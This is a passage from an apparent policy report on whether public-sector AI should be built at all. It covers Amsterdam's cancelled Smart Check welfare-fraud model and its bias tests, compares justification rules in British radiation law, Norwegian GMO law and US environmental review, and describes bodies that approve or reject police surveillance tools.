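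The two sides also meant different things by proportionality. In the register, officials argued that Smart Check would be more proportionate than the existing process because it would choose whom to investigate better than a caseworker, so fewer people would be investigated needlessly. The council objected to scoring every applicant to find a few frauds, and a more accurate model would not have answered that objection. Officials could have replied that caseworkers already read every application and the city already held the data, but this would only have shown that Smart Check was no more intrusive than the existing checks, which advocates for welfare recipients also thought too distrustful.

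### The bias test and the reweighting

In May 2022 the team ran its first version on about eleven months of recent applications. City experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To decide whether the model was fair, the team first had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depended on that choice:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
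|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch people did worse on the first three measures and Dutch people on the fourth. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch people than Dutch people. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

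The team also ran the same bias test on the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they replace a manual process. The caseworkers were biased the other way and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team knew the city would cancel the project if the bias remained, so they reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom had errors worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. The team could count each Western case with errors as 1.25 and each one without as 0.83, and do the reverse for the other group. Each group would then count as 50 people with errors and 50 without, and the model would be less likely to treat features linked to nationality as signs of error.

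The correction almost eliminated the gap by nationality on the city's chosen measure. The bias against men, which the team had not tried to correct, remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in the share of wrong flags also grew, because that measure of fairness conflicts with the one the city chose.

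Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, took the results as permission to continue, "because it was fair".

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, disagreed. He had been advising the city informally on its AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan in February 2023. In a letter to officials, he pointed out that equal treatment by nationality would not guarantee equal treatment of, for example, women with a migration background. If the team fixed that, the model might still be unfair to such women in certain postcodes. Each narrower subgroup contains fewer people, so bias against it is harder to detect.

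De Zwart also raised an objection that testing could not resolve. He thinks nobody can predict what citizens will do, and he questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge it. This objection applies less to Smart Check than to a tool such as COMPAS, because Smart Check estimated whether an application already on file contained errors, which an investigator could check. He also complained more generally that the city had used every tool in "the responsible-AI tool kit" and still continued with something "fundamentally a bad idea".

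### The pilot

City council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. The city had been working on it for years by then, and officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, thought any plan combining an algorithm with fraud prevention deserved a discussion.

The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023 (sources differ slightly on the dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 48 of these would have been. At the caseworkers' usual rate of 7%, the city would have flagged and investigated 112 people. Even if all 48 fraudulent applicants were among them, the other 64, or 57%, would not have committed fraud. This supports the Participation Council's point about how many people the city would examine for each fraud it found.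 But it is a poor measure of the model's success, because Smart Check looked for errors worth investigating, including honest mistakes, and there were probably more than 48 such errors.

According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports suggests the 0.56 threshold was too low, which is unsurprising because more than half of the cases used to train the model had something to investigate. The team could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

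The return of bias was harder to explain. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones. This was mostly the opposite of the first model's bias. The journalists also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city said it had not checked for.

With so few applications, some of the bias could have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 90 of the men and 110 of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. A model with no bias by sex would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The actual number of wrong flags may have been higher or lower, but the small sample made it difficult to reach a firm conclusion. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model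 wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

### Disagreement about the results

Goelzer's account of the pilot is more favourable than the journalists'. Goelzer reports that the final evaluation found the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The disagreement may be partly about whether to count the number of false positives or their proportion. One of the pilot's goals was to lower the proportion. Suppose caseworkers flag 100 people, 55 of them wrongly, and the model flags 150 people, 80 of them wrongly. The proportion of wrong flags falls from 55% to 53%, but 25 more people face a needless investigation. An official could call this an improvement even if a journalist called it a failure. But this explanation doesn't fit Goelzer's statement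 that the number of false positives fell.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the manual selection, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers relies on applications from different periods.

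The journalists' account deserves more weight because Lighthouse Reports published its code and the group totals behind its analysis. But those totals came from the city, which could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of its own analysis.

### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown the model to be necessary or useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot.

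The mayor and aldermen had not turned against algorithms in general. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), their 10 October reply to the local audit office, they had called a ban undesirable and unnecessary. The audit office had found that the city's rules for managing algorithms gave enough attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks. It recommended adding a feasibility test for proposed algorithms and urged the mayor and aldermen to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias.

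The decision to cancel Smart Check depended on that last question. Groot Wassink stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. A pilot of 1,600 applications could hardly have provided that certainty. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

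Council members then examined the evaluation in committee, and two parties asked for a technical session, which took place in March 2024. On 17 April the council agreed to end the project. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the final shelving in the autumn of 2024, which doesn't match the city's account.)

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been realistic, the model would have paid for itself in under three months, so the risk was reasonable on the city's own figures. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally.

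The Participation Council no longer exists. On 12 December 2023, weeks after Groot Wassink's announcement, the mayor and aldermen proposed repealing the ordinance that governed it, and Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) records the repeal. The timing doesn't show that the proposal and the announcement were connected.

### Two readings of the case

On the favourable reading, testing worked. The team found bias in a first trial that had no consequences for applicants, tried to correct it, and then found that the correction failed on live applications. The city gave up after one pilot instead of running a harmful system for years. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Nobody could have known in March 2022 how a reweighted model would perform, and a city that cancelled every project its advisers distrusted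 would lose some good ones.

The critical reading is that testing delayed an answer the city already had. Twenty months passed between the Participation Council's advice and the alderman's decision. The council had warned of discrimination, and van der Vliet was not surprised when the pilot found it. But the bias test could not show whether scoring every applicant was proportionate. If the reweighted model had stayed fair during the pilot, the city would probably have kept using it without answering that objection.

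The evidence supports the favourable reading of why Smart Check ended and the critical reading of what the city never decided. The claim that nobody asks whether to build fails here, since the team had to complete an assessment that asks why the city wanted an algorithm, and an official advisory body told the city not to build it. But that body had no power to stop the project. The city council had political authority over the alderman, but officials told the council about the project too late for it to make an early decision.

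IJmker gives some support to the claim that compliance crowds out the question of whether to build. She was glad that staff had been careful, but worried that their "many protocols" had obscured larger questions about values, such as what the city thinks of profiling. These, she said, are "something you cannot put into a checkbox". Her testimony would be stronger evidence if Amsterdam seemed to have discussed such questions more before it had the protocols, but the old Fraud Scorecard, which included gender and neighbourhood among its risk factors, doesn't suggest that it had.

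A council vote in the spring of 2022 would have required few resources and come before most of the testing. Members might well have approved the pilot, but they would have had to explain rejecting the Participation Council's advice. After the cancellation, Bodaar ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but he also said that perhaps it was not yet the time for it, which leaves open whether the purpose was wrong or the technology was just too immature. De Zwart suggested instead using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

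### The return to manual selection

When the city stopped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Van der Vliet agreed that the manual process discriminated and added that her group had always said so. She saw this as a reason to change how the city treats applicants, not to automate the selection.

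The city has begun to address bias in the manual process, though slowly. Groot Wassink wrote in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, that the city cannot fully prevent bias because every person has it. A second employee checks every decision on an application, and Groot Wassink planned a pilot that would add random checks to those based on suspicion. The random checks would let the city estimate how often each group makes errors and compare that with how often caseworkers suspect the group. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

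## Fields where a project must be justified before it is made safe

Amsterdam's officials had to write down why they wanted Smart Check, but the advisers who rejected their reasons couldn't stop them. Some laws outside AI give somebody the power to stop a project. Under British radiation law and Norway's law on genetically modified organisms, a government can refuse a product because its benefits are too small for the risk. US environmental law requires agencies to study the option of not going ahead, although they may still go ahead. All three laws are old enough to show whether people still ask if a project is worth having once the law routinely requires them to ask.

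### The justification principle in radiation protection

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose recommendations EU and British law follow, has three principles. Justification comes first: "Any decision that alters the radiation exposure situation should do more good than harm." The second, optimisation, means keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. The third sets limits on the dose a person may receive.

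IRPA, the international association of radiation protection professionals, advises people who are optimising a practice to treat its justification as settled and "not re-open that fundamental question". Halving the dose from a prison's body scanner optimises it but does not show that the prison needs a scanner.

EU law has required member states to justify new practices in advance since at least 1996, and the 2013 Euratom directive restates the principle. Under its chapter *System of Radiation Protection*, those who decide to introduce a practice must do so with the intent that its benefit outweighs the harm to health. The chapter *Justification and Regulatory Control of Practices* requires member states to ensure that new types of practice are justified before anyone adopts them, and to consider reviewing old ones when important new evidence appears.

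In Britain, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2004) give the decision to a government minister, who consults the health, safety and environmental regulators. The minister decides on a type of practice, not on one company's product or site. The regulations also ban adding radioactive substances to certain goods, according to UK government guidance, while all other new practices require the minister's decision.

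### A gas meter that Britain refused

In January 2012 a Cambridge company, Sentec, applied to put a small source of americium-241, a radioactive material also used in smoke detectors, in household gas meters. The source would ionise the gas, and the meter would calculate the flow by detecting the ions downstream. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Justification Decision on an application for the use of an ionising source* (2013) describes how officials weighed the proposal.

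The expected doses were very low in normal use and close to the accepted criteria if the source broke down. The officials worried mainly that mercury in the gas supply might slowly corrode the source and cause a leak that nobody noticed for years. Sentec had theoretical evidence that this was unlikely, but had not tested the source in gas over a long period.

As the benefit, Sentec cited the government's own estimates of what smart meters would save. Officials refused to count most of those savings, because a smart meter can measure gas without a radioactive source. They counted only what the source would add, such as a cheaper meter that might last 20 years, and Sentec had not put a figure on that. Officials also noted that energy suppliers usually choose the meter, so householders would have less say than they do over a smoke detector. Once the meters were in people's homes, the later rules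 on optimisation and dose limits would not apply.

The minister refused in January 2013 because he could not be confident that the benefits would outweigh the harm. A strict safety regulator might have refused too, since the main problem was uncertainty about leaks. But unlike a safety regulator, the minister weighed the risk against the benefit, which was a somewhat cheaper meter. The same risk might have been worth taking for a device that saved lives.

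Officials who assessed a welfare-fraud model in this way would credit it only with the wrongly paid money it recovered beyond what random checks or a clearer application form would have saved.

### How often Britain says no

The UK government's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013) is public and still updated. A version that runs to March 2024 has 26 entries. Ministers approved four practices: three reactor designs and a Home Office plan to X-ray people whose age is in dispute. They found only one practice, a gas meter, not justified.

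The other entries show how applicants can avoid a decision on the merits. Seven applicants withdrew, three entries record no decision, and in seven cases officials ruled that the practice already existed and so needed no new justification. One of these seven cases was a toaster containing a smoke detector. The Department of Trade and Industry's *Determination Outcome by the DTI S.o.S. on the use of ionizing radiation* (2005) classed it with other smoke and fire detectors, so officials did not have to decide whether a toaster needed one.

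In the remaining four cases officials ruled that the practice was new, so the applicants needed a full justification. Two of them sold equipment for X-raying vehicles with people inside. Neither appears in the register again, so the requirement may have stopped them without anyone recording a refusal. The Home Office has since applied to X-ray lorry cabs while the driver is inside at British ports, according to a register update of December 2025.

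### Reactors the government had already chosen

The outcome of the same procedure seems much less open when ministers want the project. In July 2024, the nuclear industry's trade association applied for a justification decision on a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce. World Nuclear News' *Regulatory justification for Rolls‑Royce SMR* (2026) reports that, while the application was pending, the government selected the design for the country's first small-reactor project and announced that a site in Wales would host three of the reactors. The environment secretary approved the application in March 2026.

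The public consultation asked whether the design was new, whether the application defined it suitably, and whether the application contained enough information for an assessment. Defra (2025), the environment department, excluded wider nuclear policy from the consultation, which drew 50 responses. Defra had promised to consult the public again on a draft decision, but the UK government's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification* explains that the benefits so clearly exceeded the harms that a second consultation "would not serve a useful purpose". Defra's *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026) notes that both Houses of Parliament still had to approve the legislation giving effect to the decision.

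The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent taskforce's report to the UK government, had already criticised the procedure. It described justification decisions as high-level summaries of the benefits of nuclear power, padded with "boilerplate text". Each decision costs the department about £750,000 and the developer up to the same amount, and can add two years of work that other regulators later repeat. The taskforce thought it implausible that a reactor with planning permission and a nuclear site licence could fail the justification test. It also noted that the maker of a new CT scanner doesn't have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile.

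The taskforce wanted planning permission, a site licence or an advanced stage of the design assessment to count as justification. A licence is mainly about safety, so this would allow a judgement about safety to replace one about whether to build. In its March 2026 response, the UK government preferred to seek one ruling covering all light water reactors. Every design approved so far is of this type.

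A single ruling for a whole class of designs is easier to defend than a separate ruling for each. Whether Britain should have nuclear power is for elected politicians to decide, and they have decided. Repeating the argument for every similar design costs money and leads opponents to think a choice is still open when ministers have already made it. But a broad class can include designs that differ in ways nobody has considered.

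### Norway's Gene Technology Act

Under Norway's *Gene Technology Act* of 1993, a genetically modified organism must be safe, and the authorities must also give "considerable weight" to whether releasing it would benefit society and promote sustainable development. They consider ethics as well. An advisory board assesses each application, and the government decides. *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms* (Myskja and Myhr, 2020) describes how this has worked.

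Companies apply to the EU, and Norway accepts what the EU approves unless it finds grounds to refuse under its own Act. Between 1997 and 2017 it banned ten genetically modified plants that the EU had approved. It gave a lack of social utility as a reason in all ten cases, but in nine it also cited a risk to health or the environment, such as genes for antibiotic resistance spreading to bacteria. The benefit test therefore seldom decided a case alone, though it may have made officials less willing to tolerate an uncertain risk. A report from a Norwegian research institute (FNI, 2007) found that the clauses on utility and sustainability gave the authorities more room to refuse.

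The tenth plant, a maize called 1507, is the clearest case of refusal on ethical grounds. Its developers made it resistant to glufosinate-ammonium, a weedkiller that Norway bans at home because it is toxic to mammals. The advisory board argued that importing the maize would mean accepting risks for foreign farmers that Norway refuses for its own, and the government banned the maize in 2017. Norway does import ordinary crops that foreign farmers have treated with chemicals banned in Norway, but Myskja and Myhr consider this maize different because its developers designed it for use with the weedkiller.

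Norway has approved five genetically modified plants, all carnations in new colours. Their producer, the only applicant to answer the board's questions about benefits, cited local jobs and a wider choice of flowers. The board found these benefits negligible or no different from those of any other carnation, but a majority recommended approval because a ban on harmless flowers seemed excessive. Critics, including some board members, called this inconsistent.

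Most applicants ignored the questions. Norway is a small market, and a company that answered might seem to accept that regulators elsewhere could ask the same things. Norwegian government rules let the authorities demand more information, but Linnestad, an official at the environment ministry, has listed the lack of data on utility, sustainability and ethics as a continuing problem. The board has often had to predict social effects without evidence from the applicant, the only party that might have had it. AI vendors could likewise ignore such questions from the small cities that buy from them.

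Norway also lost little by refusing. Fish-feed producers had an exemption for 19 modified plants for six years but never used it because they feared customers would avoid the salmon. A government would find it harder to keep asking about social benefit if its main industries depended on the answer.

In 2023 an official committee proposed a single test of ethical justification, based on utility, sustainability, fair distribution and transparency. According to the Norwegian government summary, the committee would exempt field trials from this test to encourage innovation. Committee members disagreed about which genetic changes the law should cover and what assessments to require.

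### The no-action alternative in US environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they carry out, fund or permit. An agency compares the proposal with alternatives, and regulations issued in 1978 required these to include taking no action. But an agency can find that doing nothing would be better for the environment and approve the project anyway. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions but does not prohibit unwise ones.

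A dispute over the airport in Toledo, Ohio, shows how comparing alternatives can become a formality. A cargo airline wanted to move its hub there, and the Federal Aviation Administration studied only two options in detail, approving the airport's expansion or doing nothing. Residents objected that it had ignored other sites. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), an appeals court accepted the agency's choice of options because the agency had defined its goal as helping to launch a cargo hub in Toledo. Doing nothing could not have met that goal. A city can weaken the necessity test in data protection law by defining its own goal just as narrowly.

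The Act does not itself give agencies the power to refuse a project, so an agency that refuses one after a review relies on some other law. In 2020, for example, the US Army Corps of Engineers finished an environmental study of the proposed Pebble mine in Alaska. The study gave officials and opponents information, but the Corps refused the permit later that year under the Clean Water Act and its own public interest test.

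In 2023 Congress wrote the no-action alternative into the Act itself and required agencies to include any environmental harm from not acting. It also set deadlines and page limits, generally two years and 150 pages for a full study. In 2025 the White House withdrew the regulations that had governed these reviews since 1978. That May, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a review should cover. Agencies must still consider the no-action alternative, but they now have more freedom to keep that analysis short.

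### A duty to justify AI systems

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale proposed a related duty in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). High-risk systems would be unlawful by default. Before deployment, developers would have to show that their system was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that its legal basis and purposes were legitimate. Most of these requirements concern quality, and requiring a legitimate purpose is less demanding than the radiation test, since a system can have such a purpose and still do little good. But the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Wang and colleagues would for predictive optimisation.

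Adam Thierer defended the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), arguing that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone makes a strong case that it will do serious harm. Several features of AI support that position.

A general-purpose model has no single use to justify. A minister could decide whether the gas meter was justified because it did one thing, but a language model can draft letters, write software and assess welfare claims. Radiation law offers a partial answer because it requires people to justify practices rather than materials, so nobody in Britain had to justify americium in general. A council could likewise decide whether to allow "scoring welfare applicants for fraud" without judging the underlying model. Vendors would then have a reason to describe new uses as old ones, as with the toaster, and might call a fraud score "decision support".

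Developers can also build AI cheaply and in private, whereas radioactive material is hard to get and easy to detect. A duty to justify a project before development would be nearly impossible to enforce against a data scientist with a laptop. Requiring justification before use would be more practical for public agencies, which have budgets, contracts and people who can complain, but it would reach fewer of the systems that companies use internally.

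The benefits and harms of AI systems are also harder to compare. Even in radiation protection, where experts can estimate doses, the International Atomic Energy Agency acknowledges that "good" and "harm" are subjective and that applying the principle takes judgement. Amsterdam could estimate Smart Check's savings in euros, but there is no unit for the harm to an honest applicant of being treated as a suspect. Whoever decides that a city should buy the software has to make that judgement anyway, and a justification duty would at least make them give reasons.

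The most serious objection concerns cost and delay. Sentec first asked officials to treat its meter as an existing practice in November 2010, and received its final refusal more than two years later. An AI product might have gone through several versions in that time. A reactor developer may spend £750,000 on justification, which is more than Amsterdam spent on all of Smart Check. A small company might give up on a useful product, such as software that finds families who are owed money, while a large competitor could afford the application.

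A duty to justify new practices can also protect existing ones. In Britain, a practice in use before February 2018 does not count as new. If Amsterdam had a similar rule, its old Fraud Scorecard might have needed no justification, while the model meant to improve on it would have. Deciding on a whole class of practices at once reduces this advantage, because one approval then covers every company. A duty to review old practices would also reduce it.

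### What kept the question open

The gas meter and the Rolls-Royce reactor went through the same procedure under the same regulations, so the wording of the rule can't explain why one decision seems so much more open than the other. The government wanted smart meters but wasn't committed to Sentec's way of measuring gas. It had already picked the reactor and a site for it. A council that considered a fraud model only after signing the contract would be in the same position as the ministers who considered the reactor.

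It also mattered who defined the purpose. British officials would not let Sentec claim the benefits of smart metering as a whole, but the US aviation agency defined its goal so that only an expansion in Toledo could meet it. An AI rule would work better if someone outside the department that wants the system wrote the statement of purpose and the department had to compare the system with the best available alternative.

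In Britain and Norway, missing evidence could also count against the applicant, because the authorities had the power to refuse. Under the US Act, the agency only has to study the gap or explain it. This part of the British and Norwegian approach seems the most useful for public-sector AI, where a vendor may withhold performance figures or have none. It should apply mainly to uses that impose burdens on people.

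The case for copying these laws still rests on few decisions. Britain's register lists one formal refusal up to March 2024, based largely on an uncertain leak, and nine of Norway's ten plant bans cited a safety risk. These decisions show that officials can consider whether a product is worth having separately from whether it meets a safety limit, but not that they will often refuse a safe product because they object to its purpose.

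## Bodies asked to approve or reject AI systems

The law gave British ministers the power to refuse Sentec's gas meter, but few people hold a similar power over AI systems. The nearest equivalents are city councils that vote on police surveillance tools, an ethics committee at an English police force, the ethics board of a police equipment company, citizens' juries and works councils. The reviewers with a published record have approved most of what they reviewed, often after asking for changes. Advice against a system was rarely enough to stop a sponsor who badly wanted it.

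### Surveillance ordinances

Surveillance ordinances require US police forces and other city departments to get the elected council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology, including AI tools such as automatic number-plate readers. By January 2022, seven places in California and fifteen elsewhere had passed one, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet arguing for a similar law in Portland, Oregon.

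Oakland's ordinance grew out of a project that the public discovered late. City staff planned a city-wide surveillance centre from 2008 to 2013, and the council cut it back sharply after an outcry at a public hearing. By then the city had wasted millions of dollars in grant money and staff time. Media Alliance's *What Cities Can Learn from the Nation's Only Privacy Commission* reports that the council later agreed, by a narrow vote, to create a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission. The commission spent 18 months developing the ordinance, which the council passed unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018).

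Oakland City Council's *Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance* (2017), an early draft of the city's surveillance law, required departments to notify the commission's chair before applying for a grant or inviting bids, and the final law kept that rule. The commission examines a tool's likely effects and the proposed policy for using it, then advises the council. The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal safeguards civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. Elected politicians therefore have to decide whether the city should have the tool at all, and for a new tool they should decide before the city has spent much.

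These bodies nearly always approve what they review. The fact sheet lists one permanent rejection under the seven Californian ordinances, several proposals sent back to staff for more work, and no orders to stop using existing equipment. Santa Clara County had submitted policies covering more than 130 types of technology, and the other six places averaged about ten policies each. That makes roughly 190 in total, so the refusal rate was about half a percent.

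Supporters of the ordinances see the low rejection rate as a strength because it shows that departments can work under the rules. The police chief of Davis, California, said his council had approved most of his requests, and that "the real goal" was to disclose what equipment the police had. The low rate may also mean that departments stopped proposing their worst ideas, and many proposals changed during review. A manager in Oakland's transport department said the process made staff and vendors address things they might have overlooked, and that the commission's endorsement helped his proposals "sail through" the council. His account is some of the clearest testimony for the legitimation claim, although the council may have had good reason to trust a proposal that specialists had examined.

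### Plate readers in Oakland and San Diego

In October 2025 Oakland's commission advised against a $2.25 million police contract with Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates and record where vehicles go. The vote was 4–2, and the commission cited the risks of data sharing and doubts about the vendor, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). A council committee then split 2–2 after more than three hours of comments, most of them hostile, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). In December the full council approved the plan 7–1, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, voted in favour.

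The council had a better claim to decide than the commission did. Voters elect council members to weigh privacy against crime, and supporters argued that an understaffed police force needed the cameras. The *Meeting Agenda* of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission (2025) lists nine commission seats, one for each of seven districts, one at-large and one for the mayor, and two were vacant that November. The council heard the commission's advice and the objections, and decided to have the system. The case is therefore a poor example of the question "should this exist at all?" being absent or displaced, even if one thinks the council was wrong.

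But the police had been using Flock cameras since 2024, so a refusal would have meant giving up a tool they relied on. The commission also worried mainly about data and the vendor, and another company might have resolved those concerns. *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (Oakland Review of Books, 2026) reports that the city still hadn't executed the contract eight months after the vote.

About a decade ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). The costs were double the projection, and the dispute over surveillance led the city to adopt an ordinance and an advisory board like Oakland's. In 2023 the board advised against a new plan for streetlight cameras and plate readers, but the council approved it. As recently as mid-2026, a majority of the council voted to keep the Flock contract.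 McWhinney's *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (2026) reports that in October councilmember Stephen Whitburn announced that he wanted to end the contract, which gave opponents a majority. On 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end it.

PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026) calls the vote a "stunning turnaround" from five months earlier. The council could have refused both times, so the change came from politics rather than a new procedure. In Mountain View, a city in the San Francisco Bay Area, officials dropped Flock after an audit found that federal agencies could access the city's camera data without the police department's knowledge. An audit of how the system worked led the council there to reject it, which counts against the claim that audits crowd out the question of whether a system should exist.

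Such refusals were uncommon at first. According to Oakland North, eight US cities paused or cancelled Flock contracts between the summer and November 2025, while the company said it had signed 800 that year. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026) reports that the pushback has since spread in the Bay Area and that San Francisco must decide on renewal in February 2027.

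### Bans on face recognition

San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its own departments from using face recognition, in May 2019. Oakland, Berkeley, Boston and Minneapolis were among the cities that followed. The councils in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley banned the technology before their departments had asked for it. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) extends the city's ban to predictive policing technology and other biometric surveillance.

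Some governments later relaxed their bans or approval rules. New Orleans passed a ban on face recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022 its council let the police use it to investigate violent crimes. Virginia's legislature all but banned local police from using it in 2021 and relaxed the law a year later. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters loosened their surveillance ordinance so that police could try a new tool for a year before seeking approval of a policy for it.

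A reversal isn't necessarily a failure, since a council that can reject a system can also change its mind, and these decisions were public. Evasion is a more serious problem. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other forces to run face searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had spent two years receiving live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras, which the city's rules didn't allow. Even a binding ban needs auditors to check that departments obey it.

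### The West Midlands police committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, has a laboratory that builds its own predictive models. Since 2019 the force's Ethics Committee, whose volunteer members include lawyers, data scientists and community representatives, has reviewed the laboratory's projects, often while they are still proposals. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2019), the committee gives independent advice to the chief constable and to the elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force. It can recommend approval, approval with minor or major changes, or rejection, but the chief constable makes the decision.

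The committee reviewed 18 projects between April 2019 and September 2020, according to *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (Oswald, 2022). Marion Oswald, a legal scholar, has chaired the committee from the start. Members often asked how a model compared with other ways of reaching the same goal. They advised against a national project called Most Serious Violence, which was meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife. Its precision was 38% at best, so at least 62 of every 100 people flagged would have been flagged wrongly. Members also thought the safeguards against coercive police action were too weak.

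The police shelved the project partly because of this advice, according to interviews with 26 people in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024). The developers had also found an error in the code, and the model was even less accurate than they had thought. In another project, a model to predict which offenders might move on to more harmful crimes, the lab removed records of stop-and-searches that had found nothing. An interviewee from the police side said this reduced the risk of discrimination without making the model less accurate.

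The committee's advice had more influence than its formal powers suggest. One police interviewee couldn't recall ignoring a recommendation, and another complained that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for a permission the committee had no authority to give. But no public document records, project by project, whether the police followed the advice, and they sometimes dismissed it. When a committee member asked for outside legal advice on a project about modern slavery, the reply, recorded in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020), was that it was "not clear what is to be gained".

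The committee had the least authority over whether a technology should be used at all. When members doubted whether the police should be using drones, an interviewee from the police side thought they had overstepped their role, because the chief constable had already decided to use drones. Members disagreed about whether their role included such questions. Oswald writes that the committee had neither the remit nor the resources to examine the pre-emptive approach behind many of the projects, in which police act on people because of what they might do.

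It also had no reliable way to review tools once they were in use. The offender model's precision fell to 38% in 2021–22, the same figure that had counted against Most Serious Violence, but the minutes record no comment on this. The harm may have been small, because offender managers hadn't used the model much and the lab later rebuilt it.

More recent reviews follow the same pattern. In its *Annual Report 2024/25*, the West Midlands Police Ethics Panel, as the committee is now called, describes an AI chatbot that answers the force's non-emergency line. The chatbot went live after panel members had got the force to tell callers that they weren't talking to a person. Callers can now switch to a human. The panel also reviewed an algorithm for identifying high-risk stalking cases, and told its developers to come back after more work because it might produce too many errors.

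Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* says the 2024 study found that the committee's reviews didn't impede operational policing, although critics of such committees worry about delay. The committee's own chair led the study, which is a reason for caution. Members admitted in the study that some perspectives were not represented, and community groups were often unsure what the committee did. Other forces are copying the idea. Elworthy (2026) reports in *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* that Cambridgeshire announced an independent panel on police AI in November 2026. The panel is too new to have results.

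### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Axon chose the members and gave the board no veto, but the board still got a product stopped before launch. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was less accurate for some groups than for others, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

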